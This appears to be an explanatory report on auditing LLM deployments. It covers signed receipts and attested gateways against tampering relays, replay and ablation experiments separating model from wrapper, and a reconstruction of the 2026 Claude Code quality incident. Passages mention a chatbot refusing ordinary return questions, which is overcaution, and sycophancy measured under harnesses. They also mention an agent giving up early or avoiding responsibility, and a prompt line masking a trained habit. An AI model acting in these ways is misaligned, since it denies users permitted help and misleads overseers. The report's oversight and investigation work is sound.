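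The signature doesn't cover token counts or ordinary text, so a relay could still change the written answer to a customer. It is also unclear how much of the request the signature covers, because Luo and colleagues define the standard form they hash in terms of tool calls and the stopping reason. A shop that wants to detect a sentence added to its system prompt should confirm that the hash includes the system prompt. Signing the token count would be of limited help because, as Wu and colleagues point out, a signature doesn't show that the count is correct.

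### Gateways in attested hardware

Some processors can run a program in an enclave, an isolated area that the computer's owner can't read or alter. In a process called attestation, the processor hashes the program and signs a statement that this program is running, which a customer can check remotely. Attestation identifies the code but doesn't show that it is harmless, so someone still has to read it.

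Xie and colleagues designed AEGIS, a gateway that needs no help from the model provider. The customer or someone they trust first reviews the code, builds it and records its hash. For each session, a program on the customer's side requests a signed statement from the enclave and sends nothing until the hash matches. The enclave then forwards the request byte for byte to an address fixed in the reviewed code.

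Only 851 lines of code handle the customer's text, which makes a review realistic. To test this, the researchers planted ten faults for two coding agents to find. Claude Code found all ten and OpenAI's Codex found eight. This is encouraging, but planted faults in a small program are easier to find than a backdoor that a skilled operator has tried to hide.

A gateway that forwards every byte unchanged also can't do many of the jobs people use gateways for, such as compressing long prompts or adding standard messages. AEGIS prevents tampering during the live session but doesn't issue signed receipts, so it leaves little for an investigator to examine months later.

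*Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (Wang and Tian, 2026) proposes an attested gateway that produces a signed record. The shop, as the gateway's customer, sends rules with each request. It might require the gateway to try host A first, use host B only if A times out, and charge the agreed prices. When the answer is complete, the gateway's enclave signs a list of every attempt, a hash of the request it prepared for the first host, the token counts the host reported, the expected charge and a hash of the response. The shop's software checks all of this against its own copy.

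In one test, Wang and Tian removed a failed first attempt from a record so that the answer seemed to have come from the backup host alone. The check rejected the altered record. The shop can show an answer to the customer as it arrives, but should wait for the signed record before doing anything irreversible, such as paying a refund.

The gateway's operator can still withhold a record. The shop would notice, because that answer would stay unconfirmed, but an auditor who receives a set of valid records can't tell from them whether any are missing. The signed record also doesn't show which model the host ran.

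All four proposals would add very little delay, at least in the researchers' tests:

| Proposal | What a successful check proves | Whose cooperation it needs | Measured overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEX | A trusted party signed the link between this request and this response, including declared rewrites | Every party that rewrites the request, and the final signer | 0.5 to 1.5 ms to check a response, with a simulated provider |
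| sign-c | The tool calls and stopping reason came from the provider | Provider and customer | 0.0167% of response time |
| AEGIS | The reviewed code carried the request and response | Gateway operator and customer | 5.7 ms for a small request, plus 12 ms per session |
| Wang and Tian | The gateway followed the customer's rules, and the response is complete | Gateway operator and customer | 0.44 ms in software tests without an enclave |

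The enclave accounts for only 2.0 ms of AEGIS's 5.7 ms, since an ordinary relay running the same code took 3.7 ms. Large requests took longer, with 183 ms for 4 megabytes. Wang and Tian also sent 30 live requests to GPT-5.5 through an enclave at AWS. Checking the attestation took about 5 ms and setting up the session about 4 ms, while the first part of the answer took about 1.3 seconds to arrive. Their software gateway handled at most 79% as many requests per second as an ordinary one, so a busy operator would need more machines. Persuading gateway operators and providers to adopt any of this is the greater obstacle.

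None of the four proves what the host added after receiving the request. Attested hosting could provide that proof by running the model and its chat template inside the protected hardware too. Xie and colleagues cite systems that let a customer check the host's software before sending a prompt. But the customer can then use only the models those hosts offer, and someone must check that the attested software includes the template and any standing instructions.

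### Keeping less, and showing it to fewer people

A complete record of what the model was told includes what customers told the shop. This may contain addresses, complaints about health problems caused by the boots, and passwords pasted in by mistake. The shop can leave out access keys sent in a request's headers, since the model doesn't read them. It can also remove passwords from messages, but it should mark each removal so that an investigator doesn't mistake the gap for truncation.

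Replacing the text with hashes doesn't always keep it private. If a message contains only a six-digit order number, a computer can hash all one million possibilities in seconds and find the match. Guan warns about this kind of guessing, as do Wang and Tian. Adding a long random number to the message before hashing prevents it, as long as the number stays secret. In Guan's sample response, the random number appears beside the hashes, so anyone who obtains the whole response could still test guesses.

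For its own records, the shop can give each message a separate random number and store that number with the text under restricted access. When it has to delete a customer's data, the shop deletes both the text and the number. The hash stays in the sequence, but nobody can use it to test guesses about what the customer wrote.

Storage costs are easier to control. Because each request usually carries the whole conversation so far, saving every request in full repeats the early messages many times. If each of 50 turns adds one kilobyte, the 50 requests total 1,275 kilobytes but contain only 50 kilobytes of different text. The shop can instead store each message once and save a list of hashes for each request. If the harness later replaces ten messages with a summary, the list will show which ones disappeared.

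Gateways and hosts have their own reasons to keep text private. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) discusses companies that charge for reasoning and agent activity that customers can't see. Releasing records of this activity could help attackers, and could also help competitors copy the system. Hiding it also makes it easier for the company to change models, prompts and tools without affecting its customers' software. Sun and colleagues accept that full disclosure is impractical and suggest that a trusted auditor may need partial access, for example to encrypted usage records. They propose a framework with three layers: the service itself, a secure log, and checks that customers can use without seeing trade secrets.

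A sealed log could apply the same idea to hidden prompts. For each request, the host would encrypt the text the model received so that only the auditor could read it. The host would then sign the encrypted file and return it to the shop with the answer. The shop would store these files and, after an incident, send the auditor only those for the disputed conversation. The auditor could then report that the host had added a date or a refund rule, without publishing the rest of the prompt.

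Part of this already exists. According to Sun and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 returns its full reasoning to customers in encrypted form. Returning the sealed file at once prevents the host from rewriting it after learning of a dispute.

But the host could put a false version in the file from the start. The auditor can compare the logged text's length with the reported token count, and a mismatch would need an explanation. A careful host could falsify both, so a sealed log works best with a host that is willing to be audited and mainly wants to keep its prompts from competitors. The auditor's key is another risk, since a thief with both the key and the files could read every customer's conversation. Using a different key for each deployer, and requiring two people to unlock each one, would reduce this risk.

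## Working out whether the model or the wrapper caused a behavior

Suppose the shoe shop's chatbot starts refusing ordinary questions about returns. The shop has records of the requests it sent, but it can't tell from them why the model refused. The cause may be the model itself or the wrapper (the harness and all the text it adds). To find out, the shop has to rerun the same conversations with something changed. It can remove the wrapper, try the wrapper on other models, and then remove lines of the prompt one at a time.

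### Replaying the same conversations

The simplest experiment gives the model the same conversations in two arms, one with the full harness and one with as little of it as possible. A model without the order-lookup tool would fail every question about an order, whatever its instructions, so the bare arm should keep the tools and the returns policy and drop everything else.

The model version and settings have to stay the same. The shop should replay saved tool results or use a test copy of its database, so that the data don't change and repeated runs don't issue real refunds. It should also mix the requests from both arms in random order. If it ran one arm on Monday and the other on Tuesday, an overnight change by the host could look like an effect of the wrapper.

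The shop also needs a reliable way to count refusals. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models from February 2026, both directly and inside three harnesses, and scored 60,112 results. Counting refusals by keyword, instead of having another model judge the answers, would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. A keyword count could treat "I'm sorry your boots arrived damaged" as a refusal because it contains an apology, so someone at the shop should read a sample of the answers.

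### How many runs it takes

Say the shop runs 200 conversations in each arm. The bare model refuses 18 of them (9%) and the wrapped model refuses 42 (21%), a difference of 12 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much this difference would vary from one experiment to the next, is

√(0.09 × 0.91 / 200 + 0.21 × 0.79 / 200) ≈ 0.035

or 3.5 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 5 to 19 points. The wrapper almost certainly raises refusals, but the shop can't tell whether it adds 5 points or nearly 20.

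Smaller effects take far more runs. Suppose the wrapper lowers the share of conversations that the chatbot resolves from 80% to 77%. The shop wants an 80% chance of detecting this fall, and no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. Each arm then needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) / 0.03² ≈ 2,900

independent runs. The 1.96 comes from the limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the chance of detection. A fall half as large would take about four times as many runs.

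Running ten conversations 290 times each wouldn't give the shop 2,900 independent runs, because the result would depend too much on those ten conversations. The shop would usually learn more from new conversations than from repeats.

Both calculations treat the arms as separate samples. If both arms use the same conversations, the shop can usually get a more precise estimate by also looking at which results changed. Suppose 30 of the 200 conversations went from an answer to a refusal and six went the other way. The difference is still 12 points, but the interval narrows to about 6 to 18 points.

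### Crossing models with harnesses

A wrapper that causes refusals in one model may not do so in another. A factorial experiment tests this by running every model in every harness. Here are some invented refusal rates:

| | Bare | Wrapped | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 9% | 21% | +12 points |
| Model B | 15% | 11% | −4 points |

*MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of models and harnesses on medical tasks, breaks down each score in such an experiment like this:

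score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction + run-to-run variation

The interaction is whatever the separate effects of the model and the wrapper can't account for. In the table, the overall average refusal rate is 14%, Model A's average is one point higher, and the wrapped average is two points higher. If these effects simply added up, Model A would refuse 17% of the time when wrapped. It refuses 21% of the time, so the interaction is four points. Wrapping also raises the refusal rate by four points on average, though neither model's own rate rises by four points.

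Interactions are also harder to measure. The wrapper's effects on the two models differ by 16 points, but with 200 separate conversations for each percentage, the 95% interval for that difference is about 6 to 26 points.

Gringras found a larger interaction in real models. One harness, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, gives them to helper agents and combines their answers. On a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower for safety in this harness, while Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher. The choice of harness explained only 0.5% of the variation across the whole study, so a deployer who read only that figure might overlook these large effects on individual models.

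When the harness split up a multiple-choice question, it usually dropped the answer options, so the helpers answered an open question. Gringras found that switching between these formats could shift a score by about 5 to 20 points even without a harness. Some of the apparent change in safety therefore came from the change in question format. An auditor could discover this by reading the helpers' final requests.

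### Removing lines one at a time

If the replay suggests that the wrapper caused the behavior, the engineer next runs an ablation, testing the prompt with one line removed at a time and restoring each line before removing the next. Anthropic has used this method on its own prompts.

The method can miss a cause that appears twice. If two lines both discourage the model from discussing refunds, removing either one may change nothing. The engineer can check for this by also adding each line by itself to the bare prompt, to see whether it is enough to cause refusals without the rest of the wrapper. If removing a line stops the refusals but adding it to the bare prompt doesn't cause them, the line probably works in combination with something else.

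Testing many lines also produces false alarms. If 20 harmless lines are tested independently, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The engineer should retest any suspicious line on new conversations before concluding that it caused the behavior.

Testing every combination of lines is the most thorough approach, but each added line doubles the number of versions. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five agent components. Adding up the components' separate effects explained 92% of the variation in scores. Including an interaction for every pair made the formula worse at predicting versions left out of the calculation. One-at-a-time tests may therefore be adequate in many cases, though the study used a small model answering one type of question, and the components were larger than single lines.

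### A prompt that hides a trained habit

In April 2026, OpenAI's Codex instructions for GPT-5.5 included a line that began "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and extended the ban to other creatures unless they were clearly relevant to the user's question (Willison, 2026).

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the problem to training. The training for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality gave higher scores to answers with creature metaphors. OpenAI applied these rewards only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, but the habit spread to answers without that prompt. OpenAI dropped the personality in March and removed the reward. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, so the company added the line to Codex to suppress the habit.

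Someone who tested only the product could conclude that GPT-5.5 doesn't mention goblins unusually often. Another company using the model with its own prompt might still see goblins in the output. A prompt could mask a more serious tendency in the same way, and an auditor could find it by replaying the conversation without the prompt.

The evidence could also have misled an auditor in the other direction. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. An auditor with only those figures could reasonably have blamed the Nerdy prompt, but would have been only partly right.

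OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without any instruction line containing the word "goblins". This is a ready-made ablation, although OpenAI didn't publish goblin counts with and without the ban. Removing every such line matters because the ban appeared twice, according to Random Chaos' *OpenAI's Codex system prompt bans GPT-5.5 from mentioning goblins*, a summary of an Ars Technica article. Deleting only one copy might have made no difference.

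Codex keeps separate instructions for each model, so anyone who compares GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 in Codex changes the prompt along with the model. The GPT-5.5 instructions ban mentions of goblins, while the instructions for earlier models in the same file don't. If GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins less often, you couldn't tell from the comparison whether the model or the ban was the reason. Deep Agents' harness profiles cause the same problem. Running both models with both prompts separates the two effects. A company choosing between finished products may still want to compare them as sold, but it can't attribute the difference to the models alone.

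### Evaluation tools add instructions too

The tool that runs the experiment may have a wrapper of its own. Inspect is an open-source tool for testing models, developed by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). UK AISI's *Deep Agent* describes an Inspect agent for long tasks whose default system prompt tells the model to act instead of announcing what it will do, keep going until it finishes, and use reasonable defaults instead of asking about every detail. Inspect adds the tester's own instructions to the end of this prompt. It also gives the model helper agents and tools for planning and storing notes.

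The default prompt makes sense for automated tests, where nobody can answer the model's questions. But it might cause the shoe shop's chatbot to skip confirming the order number when run in Inspect, and the shop could blame the model.

By default, Inspect also retries up to three times when a content filter causes the model to refuse, so testers who counted only final answers would miss some refusals. Testers can change the number of retries, replace the system prompt and turn off the extra tools. UK AISI also advises them to compare their results with those from a simpler Inspect agent, `react()`. It has seen no difference in performance between the two agents on shorter but difficult benchmarks.

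### Moving information within the prompt

The effect of a sentence can also depend on where it appears. In 2025, Neumann and colleagues tested this with six models and 50 demographic groups. They stated the user's group in either the system prompt ("You are talking to a Christian") or the user's message ("I am a Christian"), then asked for a 200-word description of each group.

A separate program scored how negative each description was, from 0 to 1. For each group described, the researchers took the gap between the most and least negative scores across all users, then averaged these gaps. The table shows how much larger the average gap was with the information in the system prompt.

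| Company | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini: −0.003 | GPT-4o: 0.127 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku: 0.227 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 0.335 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B: 0.062 | Gemini 1.5 Pro: 0.197 |

Putting the user's identity in the system prompt rather than the user's message made almost no difference to GPT-4o mini but a large difference to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described centrists as defenders of economic inequality when the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, but as pragmatic people in the middle of the political spectrum when the user's message did.

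The researchers also had the models rank four cases for a scarce resource, such as a loan or an organ transplant, in 40 scenarios. They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. In one organ transplant example with a Black user, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the patients A, C, B, D when the user's race was in the system prompt, and A, B, C, D when it was in the user's message. Only B and C changed order, out of six possible pairs, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67.

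The paper gives the average values of tau only in charts, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. In five of the six models (all but Claude 3.5 Haiku), identifying the user in the system prompt moved the rankings further from those for an anonymous user than identifying them in the user's message did. When the researchers only hinted at the user's identity by mentioning interests and values, the larger models' rankings moved further when the hints were in the user's message.

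However, the experiment changed the instructions as well as the position of the information. The system prompt told the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity", but the user's message did not. This could explain some of the difference, especially in the partisan descriptions of centrists. A cleaner test would move exactly the same words from the system prompt to the user's message.

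These models are several generations old, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison on current ones. The closest newer study is *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), which used the system prompt to give the model, rather than the user, a political identity. It also varied what users revealed about themselves. The effects were mostly additive, and no interaction explained more than 4.2% of the variation in the models' positions.

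Other recent work partly supports the concern about hidden prompts. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) examined image generators that use a language model to expand the user's request. Removing the default system prompt greatly reduced the number of demographic terms the language model added. But a bias test that signals the user's demographic group in only one way can mislead. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared names, dialect, past conversations and explicit labels, and its conclusions about bias varied with the cue.

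### Why studies of coding agents disagree

When an agent misbehaves, its deployer wants to know whether to look first at the model or the framework. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) seem to give opposite answers, although both used results from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems.

| | Ma and colleagues | Mehtiyev and Assunção |
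|---|---|---|
| Outcome | How the agent worked, such as how much it explored, edited and tested | Whether the agent solved the problem |
| Measure | Share of the variation in behavior explained by the framework or the model | Agreement between agents on each task, and gaps in success rates |
| Sample | 126 combinations of model and framework, from 43 frameworks | 19 agents, from 8 frameworks and 14 models |
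| Finding | The framework explained more in 44 of 63 comparisons | Agents agreed on 71% to 93% of tasks if they shared a model, and 47% to 88% if they shared a framework |

Both findings can be true, because a framework can change how an agent works without changing whether it succeeds. In Mehtiyev and Assunção's own data, for example, the instructions in the SWE-agent framework were 350 characters long, while those in the OpenHands framework were 5,602. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the agents used different tools in the two frameworks, but their success rates differed by less than four points. An auditor investigating a behavior such as refusing or skipping a confirmation should give more weight to Ma and colleagues' result, because the outcome they measured is closer to that kind of behavior.

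Their 63 comparisons have weaknesses, though. The researchers sorted the agents into types by behavior before comparing the framework's and the model's influence on behavior within each type, and this sorting may have affected the result. Among agents with long, exploratory runs, the model had more influence than the framework in 12 of 18 comparisons. The researchers also treat each framework as a bundle of prompts, tools and other design choices, so they can't tell how much of its effect comes from the prompt.

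Mehtiyev and Assunção also conclude that the framework matters less as models improve. The gap in success rates between frameworks fell from 19.4 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.8 with Claude 4 Sonnet and 0.9 with Claude Opus 4.5. But the first two gaps are between SWE-agent and OpenHands, while the last is between OpenHands and a different framework, Sonar. Another framework, from EPAM, reached 76.8% with Claude 4 Sonnet, and including it would raise the gap for that model from 3.8 points to 10.2.

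The smallest gap amounts to about five tasks out of 500, and each agent ran each task only once. A set of 500 tasks is too small to measure small gaps reliably. Pairs of agents with the newer Claude models disagreed on 7% to 15% of tasks. At that rate, an 80% chance of detecting a three-point gap would require roughly 600 to 1,300 tasks.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) also casts doubt on the trend. It tested a prediction, made in advance, that harnesses would matter less for stronger models on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, but the results didn't follow that pattern. Opus, the strongest Anthropic model tested, had the largest gap between harnesses, at 28 points.

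*Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) helps explain why public leaderboards can't easily settle the question. It analyzed 166 runs of SWE-bench Verified and attributed 53% of the variation in ability to the model, 38% to the framework and 9% to the particular pairing. But 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one framework, so the data often couldn't separate the two. In the 35 runs where models and frameworks overlapped properly, the model's share was 81%, the framework's 14% and the pairing's 5%. These estimates are rough, and the 95% interval for the framework's share runs from 2% to 39%.

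The pairing of model and wrapper can still matter when it accounts for only a small share of the variation in results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result in the overlapping runs, 53%, with EPAM's framework. GPT-4o scored only 26% with that framework, but 38% to 39% with two others.

The shares also depend on which models and harnesses the researchers choose. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) chose three models with similar scores, and found that changing the harness caused 7.8 times as much variation as changing the model. When models score nearly the same, almost any difference between harnesses will look large by comparison. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compared systems across many benchmarks, and found that the best and worst models were 5.2 times as far apart as the best and worst harnesses.

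The same thing happens with system prompts. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 12 political personas, some of them extreme. The prompt explained about 88% to 93% of the variation in the models' economic and social views, and the model explained less than 3%. They cite another audit that kept the persona fixed and varied the questionnaire's wording, in which the model explained more than 90%. A shop choosing between two similar models and three mild prompts can't rely on either figure, so it has to test its own options.

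### What a replay can't settle

A commercial host may add its own text, such as a date or a style rule, to every request, including those in the bare arm. The comparison still shows what the shop's wrapper does when that text is present. But the shop can't tell whether the bare arm's 9% refusal rate comes from the model's training or the host's instructions, because removing the shop's own lines leaves the host's text in place.

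With an open model, the shop can run a copy on its own server, where it controls the chat template and any default text. If refusals drop there, the host's instructions are a likely cause, although differences in how the host runs the model could also explain the drop. For a closed model, the shop would need the host to run the test without the hidden text or to disclose that text.

A replay can also mislead if the host's prompt has changed since the original conversation. Suppose a customer complains in March about a refusal in December. In December, the host's prompt contained a cautious line about refunds that caused refusals only in combination with a line in the shop's prompt. The host removed its line in January, so when the shop replays the conversation in March, the model answers normally with or without the shop's line. The shop would wrongly conclude that its own prompt had played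 no part.

If a replay doesn't reproduce the refusal, the wrapper may still have caused it at the time. If the refusal does recur, the replay shows that the current model and wrapper can produce it together, which is useful but doesn't prove that the same thing happened in December.

The shop can prepare for this by running a fixed set of conversations every week, with and without the wrapper, and keeping the results. If refusals rise in both conditions on the same day and the shop has changed nothing, the cause is probably at the gateway or the host. The shop would still need the host's records to learn whether the host changed its hidden text or the model itself.

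## Investigating an incident when several layers changed

An incident usually starts with complaints, and at first nobody knows whether they have one cause or several. Meanwhile, companies keep updating their software and old logs expire. An investigator should work in this order:

1. Preserve the records. Turn off automatic deletion, copy the logs, and ask the gateway and the host to keep theirs, giving them the response IDs.
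2. Fix the component versions. Note the model, harness, framework, packages and gateway configuration that each affected session used, and stop automatic updates on the test machines.
3. Build a timeline of changes in every layer, with times in UTC. Include changes that look harmless.
4. List the sessions each change could have reached. Some changes affect only one model, one price plan or one kind of session.
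5. Reproduce the fault under the conditions of an affected session.
6. Remove the suspected changes one by one, then in combination.
7. State your confidence in each cause, and list the complaints that remain unexplained.

The decline of Claude Code in March and April 2026 is a good test case because Anthropic published a detailed explanation and some users had kept their own evidence.

### Three changes to Claude Code

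After weeks of user complaints about Claude Code's quality, Anthropic published a postmortem on April 23, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Anthropic attributed the decline to three changes in the harness. The changes also affected the Claude Agent SDK and an assistant called Claude Cowork, but Anthropic said the API and the systems that run the models were unaffected.

The earliest change, on March 4, lowered the default reasoning effort for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 from high to medium. Effort controls how much the model reasons before it acts. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that Claude Code appeared to have frozen. Users could switch back to high, but most kept the default. Anthropic says it reversed the change on April 7 and now calls it "the wrong tradeoff".

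On March 26, Anthropic introduced a bug that kept deleting the same two models' earlier reasoning. This reasoning normally stays in the conversation so the model can still see why it made earlier edits. Anthropic clears its cache of recently processed text after a period of inactivity. When someone returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the old reasoning once, to reduce the text that needed processing again. Instead, with every later request in that session, it instructed the API to keep only the latest block of reasoning.

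If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning for the current task disappeared. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had started, and users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. The requests also stopped matching the cached text, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

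The last change was a length instruction, which Anthropic added to the system prompt on April 16, when it released Opus 4.7. That model tends to be wordy. The instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more detail. It affected Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic removed it on April 20.

An investigator's timeline needs more than these three changes. In the Hacker News thread *Issue: Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates*, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team wrote that Opus 4.6 had set its own reasoning length by default since February 9. Claude Code's *Changelog* lists further changes, as do copies of the release notes on the tracking site NewReleases, *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68* and *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.117*.

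| Date (2026) | Change | Where it is documented |
|---|---|---|
| February 9 | Opus 4.6 starts deciding how long to reason | Cherny's post |
| March 4 | Default effort drops to medium | Release notes, postmortem |
| March 13 | Opus 4.6 gets a context window of a million tokens by default on three price plans | Changelog |
| March 26 | The deletion bug appears | Postmortem |
| April 1 | Claude Code stops producing summaries of the model's reasoning by default | Changelog |
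| April 7 | Default effort returns to high for some users | Changelog, postmortem |
| April 10 | Anthropic fixes the deletion bug | Postmortem |
| April 16 | Anthropic adds the length instruction | Postmortem |
| April 20 | Anthropic removes the length instruction | Postmortem |
| April 22 | Default effort returns to high for Pro and Max subscribers | Release notes |

Some of the changes Anthropic didn't blame could plausibly have contributed too. One user on Hacker News found the million-token window unusable for complex code, turned it off and got roughly the old quality back. Another got it back by raising the effort setting and stopping the model from choosing how long to reason. These were informal tests by people who knew what they had changed, so the results are only leads.

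### Which change reached which session

Suppose three programmers at the shoe shop use Claude Code, and each has saved one bad session from that spring. The table shows which changes could have affected those sessions.

| Session | Medium effort by default | Deletion bug | Length instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 30 | Yes, with Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 | Yes, with the same models, if the session had been idle for over an hour | No |
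| April 12 | Only for Pro and Max subscribers | Only in a version from before the fix | No |
| April 17 | Only for Pro and Max subscribers with Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 | Only in a version from before the fix | Yes, with all three models |

According to the changelog, the reversal on April 7 covered users with Team and Enterprise plans, users who paid through an API key, and users who reached Claude through cloud companies such as Amazon. The release notes for version 2.1.117 indicate that Pro and Max subscribers stayed on medium for about two more weeks, until after April 20, when Anthropic says it had resolved all three issues. A support agent who relied only on Anthropic's postmortem would wrongly tell a Pro subscriber that no known change applied to an up-to-date session on April 12.

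The statement that the API was unaffected is also easy to misread. Programmers who paid for Claude Code through an API key got the medium default, although companies that called Claude from their own software didn't. The original release notes, from March 4, mention only Opus 4.6 and only Max and Team subscribers, so the change either reached more people than Anthropic had announced or spread later.

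The investigator also has to know which version was running when the incident happened. Installing an update doesn't normally change a program that is already open. People who left sessions open for days were the most likely both to trigger the deletion bug and to still be running the old version after April 10.

Version numbers can also help rule out a cause. In the Hacker News thread on Anthropic's postmortem, a user wrote that the newest version available from Homebrew, a service for installing software on Macs, was 2.1.108, and concluded that it still had the faults. The changelog dates that version to April 14, after the fix for the deletion bug and before the length instruction, so it probably had neither problem. A Pro subscriber using it would still have had medium effort.

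The effort setting and the deleted reasoning are both possible causes of the fault in the March 30 session. To separate them, the programmer could test four versions of the same task: high effort with the reasoning intact, high effort with the reasoning deleted, and the same two at medium effort. The fault might occur only when both causes are present. After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI similarly concluded that changes which "had looked beneficial individually" may have caused the problem in combination (quoted in Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*).

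### Why Anthropic's tests missed them

Anthropic's tests had already shown that medium effort slightly lowered intelligence and made waits much shorter on most tasks. Anthropic thought users would prefer this tradeoff, but they didn't. Better tests of the code would not have caught this misjudgment of what users wanted.

The deletion bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and Anthropic's own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions left idle for over an hour. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to find. One ran only inside Anthropic and changed how its servers queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the version that customers had. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

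A commenter on Hacker News suggested that such a test could pass because a programmer would naturally check that Claude Code deleted the old reasoning after an idle hour, which it did, but not whether it then kept the reasoning on the following turns. When Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer, the reviewer found the bug with Opus 4.7 and access to all the related code, but not with Opus 4.6.

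Anthropic had tested the length instruction for several weeks and found no loss of quality. During the investigation, it ran ablations on the system prompt with a broader set of evaluations, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic then removed the instruction.

This result is weaker than some news reports suggest. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, for example, calls it a 3% drop in quality and doesn't mention that it came from a single evaluation. Anthropic didn't publish the number of tasks, the margin of error or the results of the other evaluations. An effect of that size can take thousands of runs to measure, and someone who tests many prompt lines on many evaluations will find some drops by chance. Chance is a somewhat less likely explanation here because two models showed the same drop. Anthropic also says the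 instruction lowered quality "in combination with other prompt changes", so its effect could differ in another prompt.

Removing the line was still sensible, because wordier answers would do little harm for a while, and a company can act on evidence that is too weak for an investigator's report.

Anthropic has promised to have more staff use the public version, to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to the system prompt, and to release risky changes gradually. These commitments don't include telling users about every prompt change. Gradual releases will probably help Anthropic catch faults sooner, but they also make an outside investigation harder, because some users of the same version may have a change that others don't.

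### What users measured

The most substantial outside evidence was a report that Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, filed on GitHub in early April. It drew on 6,852 saved sessions and 234,760 tool calls, and described Claude shifting from reading code before changing it to changing it straight away. According to Claw Times, a news site that took its figures from The Register, the average number of times Claude read code before an edit fell from 6.6 to 2. A script that looked for signs of Claude giving up early or avoiding responsibility found none before March 8, then about ten a day until the end of the month.

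Cherny objected that Claude Code had begun hiding the model's reasoning, so the saved sessions no longer contained it. A program analyzing those sessions could count hidden reasoning as absent. This is a fair criticism of the report's estimates of how deeply Claude reasoned, but it doesn't affect counts of file reads and edits, which the sessions still contained.

InfoQ found that the symptoms in the report closely matched Anthropic's three causes, but the dates match less well. By the report's estimates, reasoning had fallen by about 67% by late February, before any of the three changes. On Hacker News, a user who claimed authorship of the report said the problem persisted with effort set to maximum, where the medium default wouldn't apply. The deletion bug arrived on March 26, more than two weeks after the script had started finding problems. So either the analysis is wrong in places or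 there was another cause as well. One commenter suggested that the team's many simultaneous agents had made its code too messy for Claude to work on, but nobody outside the team could check this.

Other figures are harder to use. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that the security company TrustedSec measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. The figure combined defects, security problems and task completion, but the article doesn't explain how. Nolan also cites Veracode, which found security flaws in 52% of the coding tasks it gave Opus 4.7, compared with 51% for the much older Opus 4.1. These similar rates suggest that the security of Claude's code had hardly changed, so they are poor evidence of a sudden decline.

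Many users noticed nothing, and one pointed to an independent tracker of Claude Code's performance that showed no problem. The complaints could still be accurate, because a tracker that starts a fresh session for each task would never trigger a bug that occurs only after a session has been idle for an hour.

### What users disputed

Anthropic called idle sessions a "corner case". Willison (2026), commenting on the postmortem, had 11 such sessions open after closing dozens more, and estimated spending more time in old sessions than in new ones. Several people on Hacker News worked the same way. If these users are typical, the bug affected ordinary use, and Anthropic's tests had a larger gap than that term suggests.

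Some users suspected that Anthropic's real aim was to save computing power. The company told Nolan that demand had stretched its systems but that the faults had specific technical causes, and it says it never intentionally degrades its models. The same change can be made both to save computing power and to reduce delays. Outsiders can't determine the motive, but they don't need to know it to establish what the change did.

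The complaint about notice has better support. Nolan reports that before the postmortem, Anthropic's executives had said the changes behind the complaints were in the public changelog. The effort change was in the release notes, but the changelog has no entry for the deletion of old reasoning, its fix or the length instruction. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) quotes Rajesh Jethwa, of the consultancy Digiterre, as saying that developers most need notices during an incident, even before anyone knows the cause. The postmortem came seven weeks after the first change.

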